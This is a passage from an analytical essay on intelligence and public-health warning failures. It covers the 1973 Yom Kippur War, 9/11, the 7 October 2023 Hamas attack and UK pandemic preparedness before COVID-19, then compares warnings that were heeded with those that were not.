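Under a theory known as "the Concept", Israeli military intelligence expected Egypt to attack only once it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking back. General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, therefore watched Egyptian airfields for signs that Egypt was preparing a bombing campaign. But Egypt had judged Israel's air defences too strong and planned to send ground forces across the Suez Canal under cover of its yearly military exercise.

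In the spring of 1973 David Elazar, the chief of staff, took the danger of war more seriously than Zeira. Israel went on a costly alert, with a partial mobilisation, but no attack followed. Historians disagree about whether Egypt intended to attack that spring. Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), writes that the Israeli command thought an attack was more likely in May than in October. Elazar complained that, after being wrong in May, he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. Betts attributes this account to a personal communication from Michael Handel, a scholar of surprise attack, so it is thin evidence for how much the May alarm mattered.

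On 25 September 1973 King Hussein of Jordan secretly told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces had moved into attack positions. On 1 October Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote that the Egyptian exercise might be hiding preparations for war, but his superior did not pass the paper to headquarters. On 4 October Egypt publicly announced the release of 20,000 reservists, which seemed to confirm that it was only holding an exercise. Soviet families began leaving Egypt and Syria at about the same time.

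Early on 6 October the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported from London that a senior Egyptian source expected war that day. Elazar asked for a large mobilisation and a pre-emptive air strike. Meir approved a large mobilisation but refused the strike, partly because she feared losing American support. The attack began at about 2 p.m., roughly four hours earlier than the Israelis expected.

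For most of this period, the failure was in analysis. Betts notes that officials disregarded signs of war because the signs contradicted finished assessments that played down the danger. Once Meir had a clear warning, she acted within hours, but Israel had planned for two days' notice. Israel's postwar Agranat Commission blamed military intelligence for its commitment to the Concept. It also faulted Elazar for having no detailed plan to hold the line with regular troops alone if the reserves could not arrive in time. Better analysis could have addressed the first criticism, but the second was Wohlstetter's point that the defence should have been able to work without warning.

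### The United States, 11 September 2001

The National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, usually called the 9/11 Commission, published its report in July 2004. Its chronology begins years before the attacks, but the gap between warning and action is clearest in 2001. On 25 January, Richard Clarke, the White House coordinator for counterterrorism, asked for an urgent meeting of cabinet-level officials about al-Qaeda, which did not take place until 4 September.

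Reports of a coming attack multiplied in the spring and summer. Most suggested targets abroad, and in response the government put forces in the Persian Gulf on high alert, moved warships out of port in Bahrain and tightened security at embassies. Domestic agencies also received briefings, but the commission concluded that they had neither direction nor a plan and never mobilised against the threat.

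On 6 August 2001, President George W. Bush's daily intelligence briefing contained an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item that year about Osama bin Laden or al-Qaeda, and the first devoted to the possibility of an attack inside the country. The article mentioned suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijacking, but did not name a date, a target or the hijackers. Bush told the 9/11 Commission that he had read the article as historical. The commissioners found no indication that he and his senior advisers discussed the danger of an attack in the United States again before 11 September.

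Lower-level officials had more specific information. On 10 July an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested that bin Laden might be sending followers to American flight schools, but his memo did not reach the bureau's leaders before the attacks. On 16 August agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whose behaviour had alarmed his instructors. CIA officers had known since early 2000 that one future hijacker had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but nobody put the two men on a watchlist until late August 2001. The search for them had hardly begun when they boarded their aircraft.

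The commission grouped its explanations into failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The table's right-hand column relates these failures to the eight-step chain from signal to working defence.

| Failure | Examples from the commission's findings | Steps in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Imagination | Analysts did not work out how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon or what signs would come first | Signal, analysis |
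| Policy | Neither the Clinton nor the Bush administration made terrorism its overriding security concern | Belief, decision |
| Capabilities | The CIA had little paramilitary capacity of its own, and air defences looked outward for foreign aircraft | Resources, working defence |
| Management | Agencies did not pool what they knew, and nobody was responsible for following a case across them | Analysis, receipt, decision |

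Only some of these are failures to act on a warning, and the failure of policy is the closest to one. Management failures include warnings that stayed within one office and orders that subordinates did not carry out. In December 1998, for example, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told his deputies in a memo that they were at war with al-Qaeda and should spare no resources. The commission found that the memo had little overall effect.

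Jack Davis's *Strategic Warning* (2003), written for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, had earlier placed more of the blame on the response. Davis concluded from the public record that intelligence officers had given a strategic warning, and that policymakers had received and believed it but had not taken adequate protective measures. He also reported a view that the warning was "inconvenient" because acting on it would have required political and economic sacrifices that officials might have accepted only if they had reached the conclusion themselves. His account relieves his own agency of some of the blame, though he includes the intelligence services among the parts of government that failed to prepare.

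Davis and the commission were partly describing different warnings. Senior officials did receive the general warning that al-Qaeda intended a major attack. The information about flight schools and the two future hijackers was more useful for stopping this plot, but it did not reach them as a warning. Dahl, who holds that precise tactical warning prevents attacks, would expect the general warning to accomplish little. Still, the general warning could have justified measures that did not require knowing the plot, such as the stricter air passenger screening that Davis says studies had begun to recommend.

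### Israel, 7 October 2023

More than a year before the 2023 attack, Israeli intelligence obtained a Hamas attack plan and called it "Jericho Wall". Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in The New York Times in November 2023 that the document, about 40 pages long, described a barrage of rockets, drones to disable cameras and automatic guns along the border, and an assault by gunmen on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. Hamas followed the plan closely in the attack. Copple writes that officers in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, dismissed it as "aspirational" 14 months before the attack because they thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities and implausible given Israel's likely retaliation.

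In July 2023 an analyst in the unit warned that a recent Hamas exercise matched the plan. According to Bergman and Goldman, a colonel in the division guarding the Gaza border praised her work but did not accept that Hamas could carry out such an attack, and advised waiting. Soldiers who monitored the border cameras later said that they had also reported unusual training near the fence and that their superiors had not taken the reports seriously.

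During the night of 6 October 2023, Israeli intelligence noticed that Hamas members had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards, along with other unusual signs. Senior army and security officers consulted one another but did not put the troops on the border on full alert. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, sent south a small team suited to stopping a limited raid. Hamas attacked at about 6:30 a.m., killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages.

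The Israeli army published summaries of its investigations from February 2025. It acknowledged that it had believed Hamas was deterred and had not prepared for a surprise attack on this scale. Shin Bet published its main findings in March. It had received versions of Hamas's attack plan in 2018 and 2022 but had not treated them as a basis for preparing the defence. It also criticised government policies that had allowed Hamas to build up its strength. In November 2025 a panel of retired officers led by Sami Turgeman judged several of the army's investigations inadequate. By the end of that year Israel had not appointed a state commission of inquiry comparable to the Agranat Commission, so no independent body with the same powers had examined ministers' decisions.

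These findings suggest that the failure was primarily one of analysis and communication. In *Early Warning Revisited* (2025), a study on the Israeli army's website, retired intelligence colonel Itai Shapira likewise traces the surprise "first and foremost" to the lack of an early warning. He adds that intelligence officers and commanders both failed to notice that their assumptions about deterring Hamas and defending the border no longer held. He uses the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir's distinction between situational surprises, in which an enemy does something unexpected that still fits the victim's understanding of the world, and fundamental surprises, in which that understanding is wrong. A better forecast of the date would address only situational surprises.

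Israeli doctrine had also made warning a substitute for standing defences. Shapira quotes Gadi Eizenkot, a former chief of staff, and Gabi Siboni, who wrote in a 2019 proposal that timely warning "eliminates the need for constant readiness" and so saves the country's resources. The decision not to order a full alert on the night of 6 October was a failure to act on ambiguous signals, but its consequences were so serious partly because few troops were in place to defend the border without an alert.

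### Betts's argument that failures are inevitable

Betts argued in 1978 that no reform could eliminate such failures, because evidence is ambiguous, people are ambivalent in their judgements, and institutions gradually neglect the reforms they adopt after a disaster. He placed most of the responsibility for major warning failures on leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. Shapira cites him for the view that analysts' biases make failure inevitable, but Betts gave more weight to the psychology of the leaders they advise.

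Each remedy that Betts considered also has a drawback. If analysts always assume the worst, governments spend heavily on threats that do not materialise and eventually stop believing the analysts. If an official devil's advocate is appointed to argue against the prevailing view, the objections become routine and easy to disregard. Giving rival agencies an equal hearing strengthens mistaken arguments as well as correct ones, and leaves the choice to leaders who lack the expertise to judge between them. Merging the agencies reduces confusion, but can remove the independent view that would have been right.

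Betts lists reforms proposed in Israel after the 1973 war, including a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central evaluation unit. The United States already had, or had recently had, a counterpart to each, and its agencies had also failed to foresee the war. The Agranat Commission also recommended making room for dissent within intelligence analysis. The Israeli army created a unit to challenge prevailing assessments, and it still had such a unit in October 2023.

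Betts showed that reforms cannot eliminate failures, but he did not rule out modest improvements. His argument still weakens the case for relying on better warning alone. It also applies to attempts to make leaders more responsive, because leaders who respond more readily will respond to more false alarms. The division between Type A and Type B failures is also less clear on his account, because he thought analysis and decision interact throughout. An analyst may, for example, soften a warning because he knows what his superiors already believe. Betts ended by recommending a degree of "tolerance for disaster".

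### What an inquiry can and cannot show

Inquiries are the best evidence of who knew what and when, because investigators can examine secret documents and question witnesses under oath. Later inquiries can also correct earlier ones. The first boards to investigate Pearl Harbor thought Japan had benefited from unusually good espionage. The congressional committee, which drew on postwar interrogations of Japanese officers, found that superior intelligence had played no part in the decision to attack and that Japanese estimates of American air strength in Hawaii had been badly wrong.

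Knowing who received a message is not enough to determine who was to blame. The US government held ten inquiries into Pearl Harbor between 1941 and 1995. The Roberts Commission was told to find out whether Army or Navy personnel had committed derelictions of duty or errors of judgement, and it found the two commanders in Hawaii guilty of dereliction (U.S. Senate, 1942). The congressional committee had a wider brief. According to the NSA's history of the inquiries, it divided the blame in 1946 between those commanders and the War and Navy Departments in Washington. In Israel, the Agranat Commission confined itself largely to the military and cleared ministers of direct responsibility. An inquiry whose terms cover only officers can make a political failure look like a military one.

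Investigators also cannot observe what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Grabo argues in *Warning Intelligence* that the United States could have avoided the disaster at Pearl Harbor by fully using its available reconnaissance. Dorn thought that a different use of resources might not have found the Japanese carriers or prevented the attack, but could have reduced the damage. Both agree that the commanders could have done more. In the terms of the earlier worked example, however, they disagree about how much of the loss a defence would have averted, so their views imply very different values for the warning.

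Inquiries also cannot show how often warnings fail, because governments rarely investigate attacks that did not happen. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim on the extreme case in which analysts predict a war and the attacker calls it off because he has lost surprise, so their successful prediction looks false. To estimate how often officials ignore good warnings, researchers also need to count the warnings that officials heeded and those that proved false.

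## Pandemic warnings before COVID-19 and what governments did with them

Governments had expected a pandemic for years before COVID-19, and no enemy was trying to mislead them about it. The disease caused an estimated 22 million excess deaths worldwide. The Cipher Brief's contributor lists it among the cases in which a valid warning never led to a decision. We can test that claim against the reports by the chair of the UK's public inquiry. In the first, *Module 1*, Hallett (2024) found a long record of inaction but also concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

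### The UK risk register

The UK government first produced a National Risk Register in 2008. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that pandemic influenza stayed at the top of it until 2020. The ranking was a strategic warning because it identified a kind of disaster but not when one would happen.

In the risk assessments that accompanied the register, officials described each danger through a "reasonable worst-case scenario". In 2019 they had two for infectious disease: an influenza pandemic that made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people, and a new infection other than influenza that made 2,000 people ill and killed 200. They had no scenario in between. By June 2023 the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19, over a thousand times the number in the second scenario.

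Officials based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus disease that infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. The expert committee that advised them in 2013 had called such an outbreak likely, but said it could give no further estimate of likelihood or impact. Officials kept the scenario and planned without accounting for that caveat.

Even for influenza, the government's 2011 strategy was only to "cope with" between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. People who called the UK well prepared meant that it could manage that many deaths, not prevent them. Nobody had updated the strategy by January 2020. For SARS, successive risk assessments cited a national contingency plan. When Hallett asked the government for it, she received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for themselves, and she was not satisfied that a national plan had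 ever existed.

### Exercises in Britain and America

In Exercise Alice, in February 2016, officials acted out an outbreak in England of MERS, another coronavirus disease, to find out what they needed to fix. In the scenario, three patients became 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before, and drew up 12 actions. These included a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on the Korean outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody completed the briefing paper or the comparison.

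Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. Over three days, more than 950 people rehearsed the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that was causing 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The organisers recorded 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the UK's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic.

A committee of ministers discussed the subject in February 2017. It agreed to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. According to Hallett, nobody at the meeting mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus. The board that officials set up the next month left both measures out of its work plan. The committee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. The table shows the state of the main preparations when the virus arrived.

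| Preparation | Where the need had come up | State by January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and contact tracing | Exercise Alice, 2016 | Designed for small outbreaks, with no way to expand quickly |
| Quarantine | Exercise Alice, 2016 | Study of East Asian methods on hold |
| Health measures at ports | Public Health England review, 2017 | Programme agreed in November 2019, not completed |
| Extra capacity in health and social care | Exercise Cygnus, 2016 | Planning incomplete |
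| Management of excess deaths | Exercise Cygnus, 2016 | Some work complete |
| Emergency legislation | Exercise Cygnus, 2016 | Draft bill complete |

In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete across the UK.

Many witnesses blamed competing work, above all Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. Two former ministers replied that Yellowhammer had helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy in 2020. The government had also built up stocks of critical medicines. But the pandemic programme was already in trouble in August 2017, when Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, wrote that the health department had not committed enough resources to it. Hallett concluded that the board would have missed its deadline with or without Yellowhammer. She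 accepted that politicians have to divide limited money and may be tempted to deal with immediate problems, a temptation that grows if voters reward relief more than prevention.

Completing the work on Cygnus would have helped hospitals and care homes but would not have prepared the UK to stop a virus. Because the exercise began in the seventh week of a simulated pandemic, participants never practised slowing the initial spread. Exercise Alice came closer to what the UK needed in 2020, even though it involved only 50 cases. Local authorities could not act on its findings because their national association did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

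The US Department of Health and Human Services ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus from China and 586,000 Americans died. The department's draft report of October 2019, which The New York Times published in March 2020, described insufficient funding, confusion about which agency was in charge, and insufficient domestic production of protective equipment. Fixing these problems required legislation, money and factories, and the government had not fixed them by January 2020. In March, American hospitals ran short of masks and gowns.

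In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent group convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, gave a broader warning in *A World at Risk*. The report described a fast-moving respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. It called for seven kinds of action, including more money from heads of government, stronger national health systems and better coordination by the United Nations. Its targets were for September 2020, so little was due by January 2020, and governments could not have done most of this in four months in any case. The UK had more than three years after Cygnus, so its delay is much better evidence of a failure to act.

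### The weeks after 30 January 2020

On 30 January 2020 the WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, which was then its highest formal alert. It knew of about 100 cases and no deaths outside China. This was a tactical warning, because it concerned a particular virus that was already spreading. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the international response for the WHO's member states, reported in May 2021 that many governments had waited to see what would happen after the declaration. It called February a lost month. It also thought the WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier.

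The declaration obliged governments to do very little. Under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs such alerts, the WHO can follow a declaration with recommendations, but they are not binding. Each government still had to make a new political decision before acting.

Hallett's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* also called February 2020 a lost month for the UK's four governments. Scientific advisers had learned that China had far more serious cases than it was reporting, and that the virus had spread abroad. The governments knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80 per cent of the population would be infected. Yet the Cabinet did not meet during the half-term break, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair any emergency committee meetings that month, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry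 report*. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) said the three devolved governments relied too much on London to lead.

Earlier overconfidence explains some of the delay. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that Hallett criticised "misleading assurances" from the health department and the common view that the UK was well prepared. Ministers could believe the virus was dangerous and still see little urgency if they thought a defence was ready. In this case, the faulty analysis was about their own institutions rather than the threat.

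Ministers announced restrictions short of a lockdown on 16 March and a full lockdown on 23 March. Hallett judges that introducing the first restrictions earlier might have shortened the lockdown or conceivably made it unnecessary. She also cites modelling that estimates a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48 per cent, or about 23,000, though this depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved. None of the governments had a plan for a lockdown, and none could test and trace on the scale of a pandemic. They had few options left by mid-March, and Hallett accepts that a lockdown was then unavoidable.

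Lack of information is a weaker excuse for what happened that autumn. Scientists had predicted a second wave from early in the pandemic, testing and data had improved greatly, and every government could see infections rising. England still did not lock down again until 5 November. Hallett thought that a short lockdown in late September or early October could have made the November one shorter and milder, or even prevented it, and she called the repeated failures inexcusable. Scotland used strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Ministers who delayed may have heard the warning and given more weight to the economic and social harm of acting, but that would justify the delay only if waiting reduced the harm, and on Hallett's account it probably increased it.

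### What the forecasts missed

Mengesha and colleagues write that planners preparing for influenza failed to anticipate transmission without symptoms, and that this made the response to COVID-19 ineffective. But in Hallett's table of past epidemics, symptomless infection was widespread in the influenza pandemics of the past century, as it was in COVID-19, though not in SARS. Infected people without symptoms do not always infect others, but health workers cannot find them by checking for fever or a cough.

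British planners therefore had two kinds of respiratory epidemic in mind. They expected influenza to spread too easily for anyone to stop, so they planned to treat the sick and manage the deaths. They expected a new coronavirus to produce a small number of visibly ill patients, whom specialists could isolate. COVID-19 combined features of both, spreading as widely as influenza and killing a larger share of those infected than the influenza pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009. Limiting it without a lockdown required mass testing and the quarantine of people who felt well. Planners had no reason to fund these measures for either kind of epidemic they expected.

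Several government departments told the inquiry that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett disagreed, because SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause dangerous outbreaks. The government's former chief scientific advisers, Mark Walport and Patrick Vallance, were among the scientists who told her that planners should have considered a wider range of scenarios. Hammond answered that her secretariat lacked the staff to do so, and that the system relied on adapting general capabilities to whatever happened. This approach is close to the capability-based planning that Mengesha and colleagues recommend, but the UK had not built the capabilities it would have needed.

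A more precise probability for pandemic influenza would have helped very little, since influenza was already at the top of the register. A forecast that people without symptoms might spread a new coronavirus could have helped much more, because preparing for that threat called for different purchases and exercises. But Exercise Alice had already drawn attention to testing and quarantine without much effect, so officials would also have had to be readier to act on a better forecast.

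### Countries that had fought SARS or MERS

South Korea and Taiwan received the same WHO alerts in January 2020 as other countries. In response to its MERS outbreak, South Korea had added isolation beds in hospitals and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing rapidly. It had also changed its law so that regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency, and they approved the first commercial test for the new virus on 4 February. The UK's main reform after the Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016 was much smaller. According to Hallett, England commissioned four new treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with eight beds in total.

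Taiwan had a serious SARS outbreak in 2003. On 31 December 2019, before anyone had identified the new virus, its officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors had reported the first cases. They soon added travel restrictions, testing and compulsory quarantine for people who might have been exposed. Taiwan, with more than 23 million people, recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020.

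Taiwan and South Korea's main advantage was their institutions. British officials could have learned from South Korea in 2016, and the health department acknowledged in September 2020 that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had better understood Asian countries' responses. But Taiwan and South Korea also had a better strategic forecast. They expected another coronavirus and, as Hallett notes, believed that they could halt it with the right infrastructure. The UK had recorded four cases of SARS and five of MERS. The effects of forecast and institutions are hard to separate, because the same outbreaks led governments both to expect another coronavirus and to pay for a defence against it. Geography also helped, since Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed.

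Experience of an outbreak was not enough by itself to prepare a country for COVID-19. SARS killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, and the government created a national public health agency the next year. Yet in 2020 Canada's death rate from COVID-19 was many times South Korea's.

### Preparedness scores and outcomes

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. They scored 195 countries from 0 to 100, using 140 questions about matters such as laboratories, laws and emergency plans. The United States came first with 83.5 and the UK second with 77.9, while New Zealand was 35th with 54. In 2020 the US and UK had some of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries, and New Zealand had one of the lowest.

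The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, a research group, tested such preparedness scores in *The Lancet* in 2022. They estimated how many people in 177 countries had caught the virus by September 2021 and what share of them had died. After adjusting for differences such as age and climate, they found no meaningful association between the scores and either measure. Population age explained about 47 per cent of the variation between countries in the share of infected people who died, and national income explained about 3 per cent.

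Trust predicted infections better than the preparedness scores did. The study cannot establish that trust was the cause, but if it was, raising trust in other people everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have reduced infections worldwide by about 40 per cent. Doing the same for trust in government would have reduced them by about 13 per cent. Trust may matter because isolation and quarantine depend on people cooperating when officials cannot watch them.

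The index also measured what countries had on paper more than how fast their leaders would use it. It relied on public information, so it could have given the UK credit for the SARS plan that Hallett was unable to find. It ranked the UK first in the world for rapid response.

Differences in how countries counted deaths may also have hidden some benefits of preparedness. Countries with good laboratories detect more of their COVID-19 deaths, which makes them look worse. Ledesma and colleagues, writing in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023, used estimates of excess deaths and adjusted for the age of each population. They found that countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have lower mortality. Even after these adjustments, the United States, which had the highest score, did much worse than its score predicted.

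## Comparisons of warnings that were heeded with warnings that were not

Most of the literature on warning, including accounts of Pearl Harbor, 9/11 and COVID-19, begins with a disaster and works back to the warnings before it. Proctor's monograph finds that much of this literature consists of long studies of single failures, and calls the lack of detailed work on successes a major gap. Successes are harder to study because, as Ikani points out, they are less visible and often stay classified. A few researchers have compared successes with failures, and their results weaken the claim that the fault usually lies in the response.

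### Why disasters alone mislead

Suppose an intelligence service follows 200 international crises, ten of which end in an attack, and it warns its government before all ten. An investigator who studies only the attacks will conclude that the service knew and that officials did not listen. Whether this is fair depends on how often the service also warned in the other 190 crises, as the table shows for two invented services.

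| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with a prior warning | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Crises with a warning but no attack | 171 of 190 | 10 of 190 |
| Chance of an attack after a warning | 5.5% | 50% |

A crisis in the set has a 5 per cent chance of ending in an attack, and a warning from Service A barely changes that estimate. After a warning from Service B, the chance is 50 per cent. If a defence costs a tenth of the loss it would avert, officials should act on every warning from B and none from A. Yet the records of the ten attacks look the same for both services.

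Studying only disasters also leaves out the warnings that worked. Suppose officials receive a good warning of each of 100 planned attacks. They act on 90 of the warnings and stop those attacks, and the other ten attacks succeed. All ten inquiries will report an ignored warning, although officials heeded 90 of the 100 warnings.

### The effect of knowing the outcome

Investigators also know how their case ended, which can change how they read the evidence. Wohlstetter noticed this in the Pearl Harbor inquiries. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff writes in his chapter *Hindsight bias* that her book strongly influenced him. He tested the effect in a 1975 paper, later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003).

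Students at two Israeli universities read short accounts of real but unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated how probable each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four were told something false. In one run of the experiment, students told no outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, and those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. The estimate rose in all 24 such comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Overall, being told that an outcome had occurred about doubled the odds students gave it.

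The students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. They read that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. A historian who picks out the neglected signals before an attack may be similarly influenced by knowing that the attack happened. In two further experiments, Fischhoff found that people who knew the outcome overestimated how much they would have known without being told it, and how much others had known.

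Doubling the odds raises a 10 per cent chance to 18 per cent. In the earlier hospital example, a defence that cost 10 units and averted a loss of 80 was worthwhile only if the chance of that loss was above 12.5 per cent. Managers who correctly did nothing at 10 per cent could therefore look negligent to an investigator whose estimate had shifted to 18 per cent.

The usual effect of hindsight bias may be smaller. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's replication database entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect, and the other two failed. However, inquiry members cannot correct for the bias just by knowing about it. The review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) found that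 warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it.

### Attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Dahl tries to avoid studying only disasters. He compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American commanders knew the Japanese plan in advance and won. He then looks at nine other surprise attacks, from the outbreak of the Korean War to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. For terrorism, he compares the 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and the September 11 attacks with a plot against New York that the authorities stopped in 1993. An appendix lists unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and 2012.

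Dahl finds that the successes had precise tactical intelligence and decision makers who were willing to act on it. If governments failed mainly because analysts lacked imagination or did not combine the available clues, better analysis should have distinguished the successes instead. He argues that both precise intelligence and willing decision makers were missing before Pearl Harbor, so he rejects the view that the Americans had enough intelligence and merely misread or ignored it. This puts him closer to Kahn than to Wohlstetter. Before the embassy bombings, officials likewise understood that the enemy was hostile but lacked a specific enough warning of the attack.

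Both of his main successes came soon after a disaster. Herman Reinhold, reviewing the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, links the receptiveness of commanders at Midway to Pearl Harbor, and that of officials in New York to the bombing of the World Trade Center earlier in 1993. The successes therefore differed from the failures in at least three ways: the intelligence was more precise, the recipients were more willing to listen, and they had recently suffered an attack. Two comparisons cannot show how much each difference contributed. The reasoning would also be circular if a historian classed a commander as receptive because he acted.

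Reinhold finds Dahl's nine other cases cursory and too focused on the United States. For the 1973 war, for example, Dahl examines why the United States failed to foresee the attack but not how Israeli leaders treated their own intelligence. He also does not explain how American leaders could have prevented the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan if they had accepted a warning. If they had no useful options, even a perfect warning would have been worth little to them.

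Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott's *Intelligence Success and Failure* (2017) also pairs cases, and explains the successes by what individuals had learned from earlier failures. In a monograph, Proctor objects that this explanation cannot account for the first failure in each pair. If officials listen to warnings mainly because they were recently taken by surprise, they will be least receptive to warnings of the first attack of a new kind.

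### Strategic warning and the Bergen Engines case

Grønning and Stenslie's 16 cases cover a wider range of threats, including the 2008 financial collapse, the destruction of ancient sites at Palmyra in Syria and the 2022 floods in Pakistan. According to Proctor's review, the chapters repeatedly stress relations between intelligence and policy staff, bias on both sides, cooperation within and between governments, and the need to state a warning directly instead of burying it in routine reports. In their KCSI essay, the editors write that people can miss, misjudge or dismiss signs of a threat, and they do not put the whole problem on either intelligence or policy staff. But the chapters average about 14 pages and rely on public information, so they often cannot establish what an intelligence service knew and when, which makes it hard to tell a Type A failure from a Type B failure.

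Their case about Bergen Engines is the best evidence that strategic warning can also be effective. Norway's parliament had already passed a new law in response to general warnings about Russian acquisitions. On 1 February 2021, Bergen Engines, a Norwegian subsidiary of Rolls-Royce, announced its sale to TMH, a Russian-controlled group. The trade publication Modern Power Systems reports that the sale was on hold by 9 March. In a press release the next day, the Norwegian Ministry of Justice and Public Security said the government needed the pause to gather enough facts to assess the sale. The government blocked the sale on 23 March, seven weeks after the announcement.

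The Norwegian government could block the sale of Bergen Engines because its powers to intervene covered every sector, so nobody had needed to foresee which company or technology Russia would try to buy. More specific rules would not have stopped the sale. The government's *Government blocks sale of Bergen Engines* explained that the company's engines and technology would strengthen Russia's military and that Russia had struggled to obtain them since the 2014 sanctions, but that export controls did not cover them. *Norway blocks first transaction on national security grounds*, by the lawyers Klevstrand and Møller (2021), adds that the sale did not require a mandatory filing either.

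Parliament could hardly have passed such a law in seven weeks, so the strategic warning shortened the response to the tactical one. This is only one case, though. The government classified many of its reasons, so calling the case a success means largely accepting the government's view of how dangerous the sale would have been.

### Failures in analysis, process and politics

Ikani's three scales give a more detailed picture of where a warning broke down. The process scale covers whether a warning reached people who could act on it, and the political scale covers how they received it. She grades three cases:

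| Case | Analysis | Process | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, COVID-19 | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| US, 2016 election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| EU, Crimea in 2014 | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |

A success on one scale can contribute to a failure on another. In 2016, American intelligence agencies correctly identified the hackers but wanted to keep the evidence secret. That July, the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, was still saying publicly that the agencies did not know who was behind the attacks.

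In the case of Russia's annexation of Crimea, the breakdown came later, after warnings had reached the right forums. The EU's delegation in Moscow warned in October 2013 that Russia might use Crimea to retaliate if Ukraine signed an agreement with the EU. An EU consulate in Crimea reported troop movements in January and February 2014. But several governments had close economic ties with Russia, and many officials did not believe it would take territory by force. Their disbelief may have been reasonable, since the EU had no intelligence collection of its own, and Ikani cites a poll of 905 international relations scholars in which only 14 per cent thought an annexation likely.

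Ikani chose the three cases to illustrate her typology, drew on 23 public records, and says the cases are not meant for comparison. Her political scale also uses different standards for different grades. A full success requires only that officials accept a warning in time and consider acting, while the lower grades depend partly on how much they did. An official who accepts a sound warning and has good reasons to do nothing could therefore be graded near either end of the scale.

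Research on conflict prevention has the same difficulty. In a 1997 report for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, Alexander George and Jane Holl linked what they called the warning-response problem to missed opportunities in preventive diplomacy. To show that a government missed an opportunity, a researcher has to show that it had an option that was likely to work and had acceptable drawbacks. This is much harder than showing that the government received a warning, such as an ambassador's cable.

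Meyer, De Franco and Otto's *Warning about War* (2020), the source of much of Ikani's evidence on Crimea, treats a warning as an attempt to persuade. On this view, the sender's reputation matters as well as the recipient's willingness to act. Colleagues discounted the warning from the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers, but might have given it more weight if it had come from a German or Italian minister. A different messenger could raise the response rate without improving the forecast or the recipients' political will.

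### International agreements after disasters

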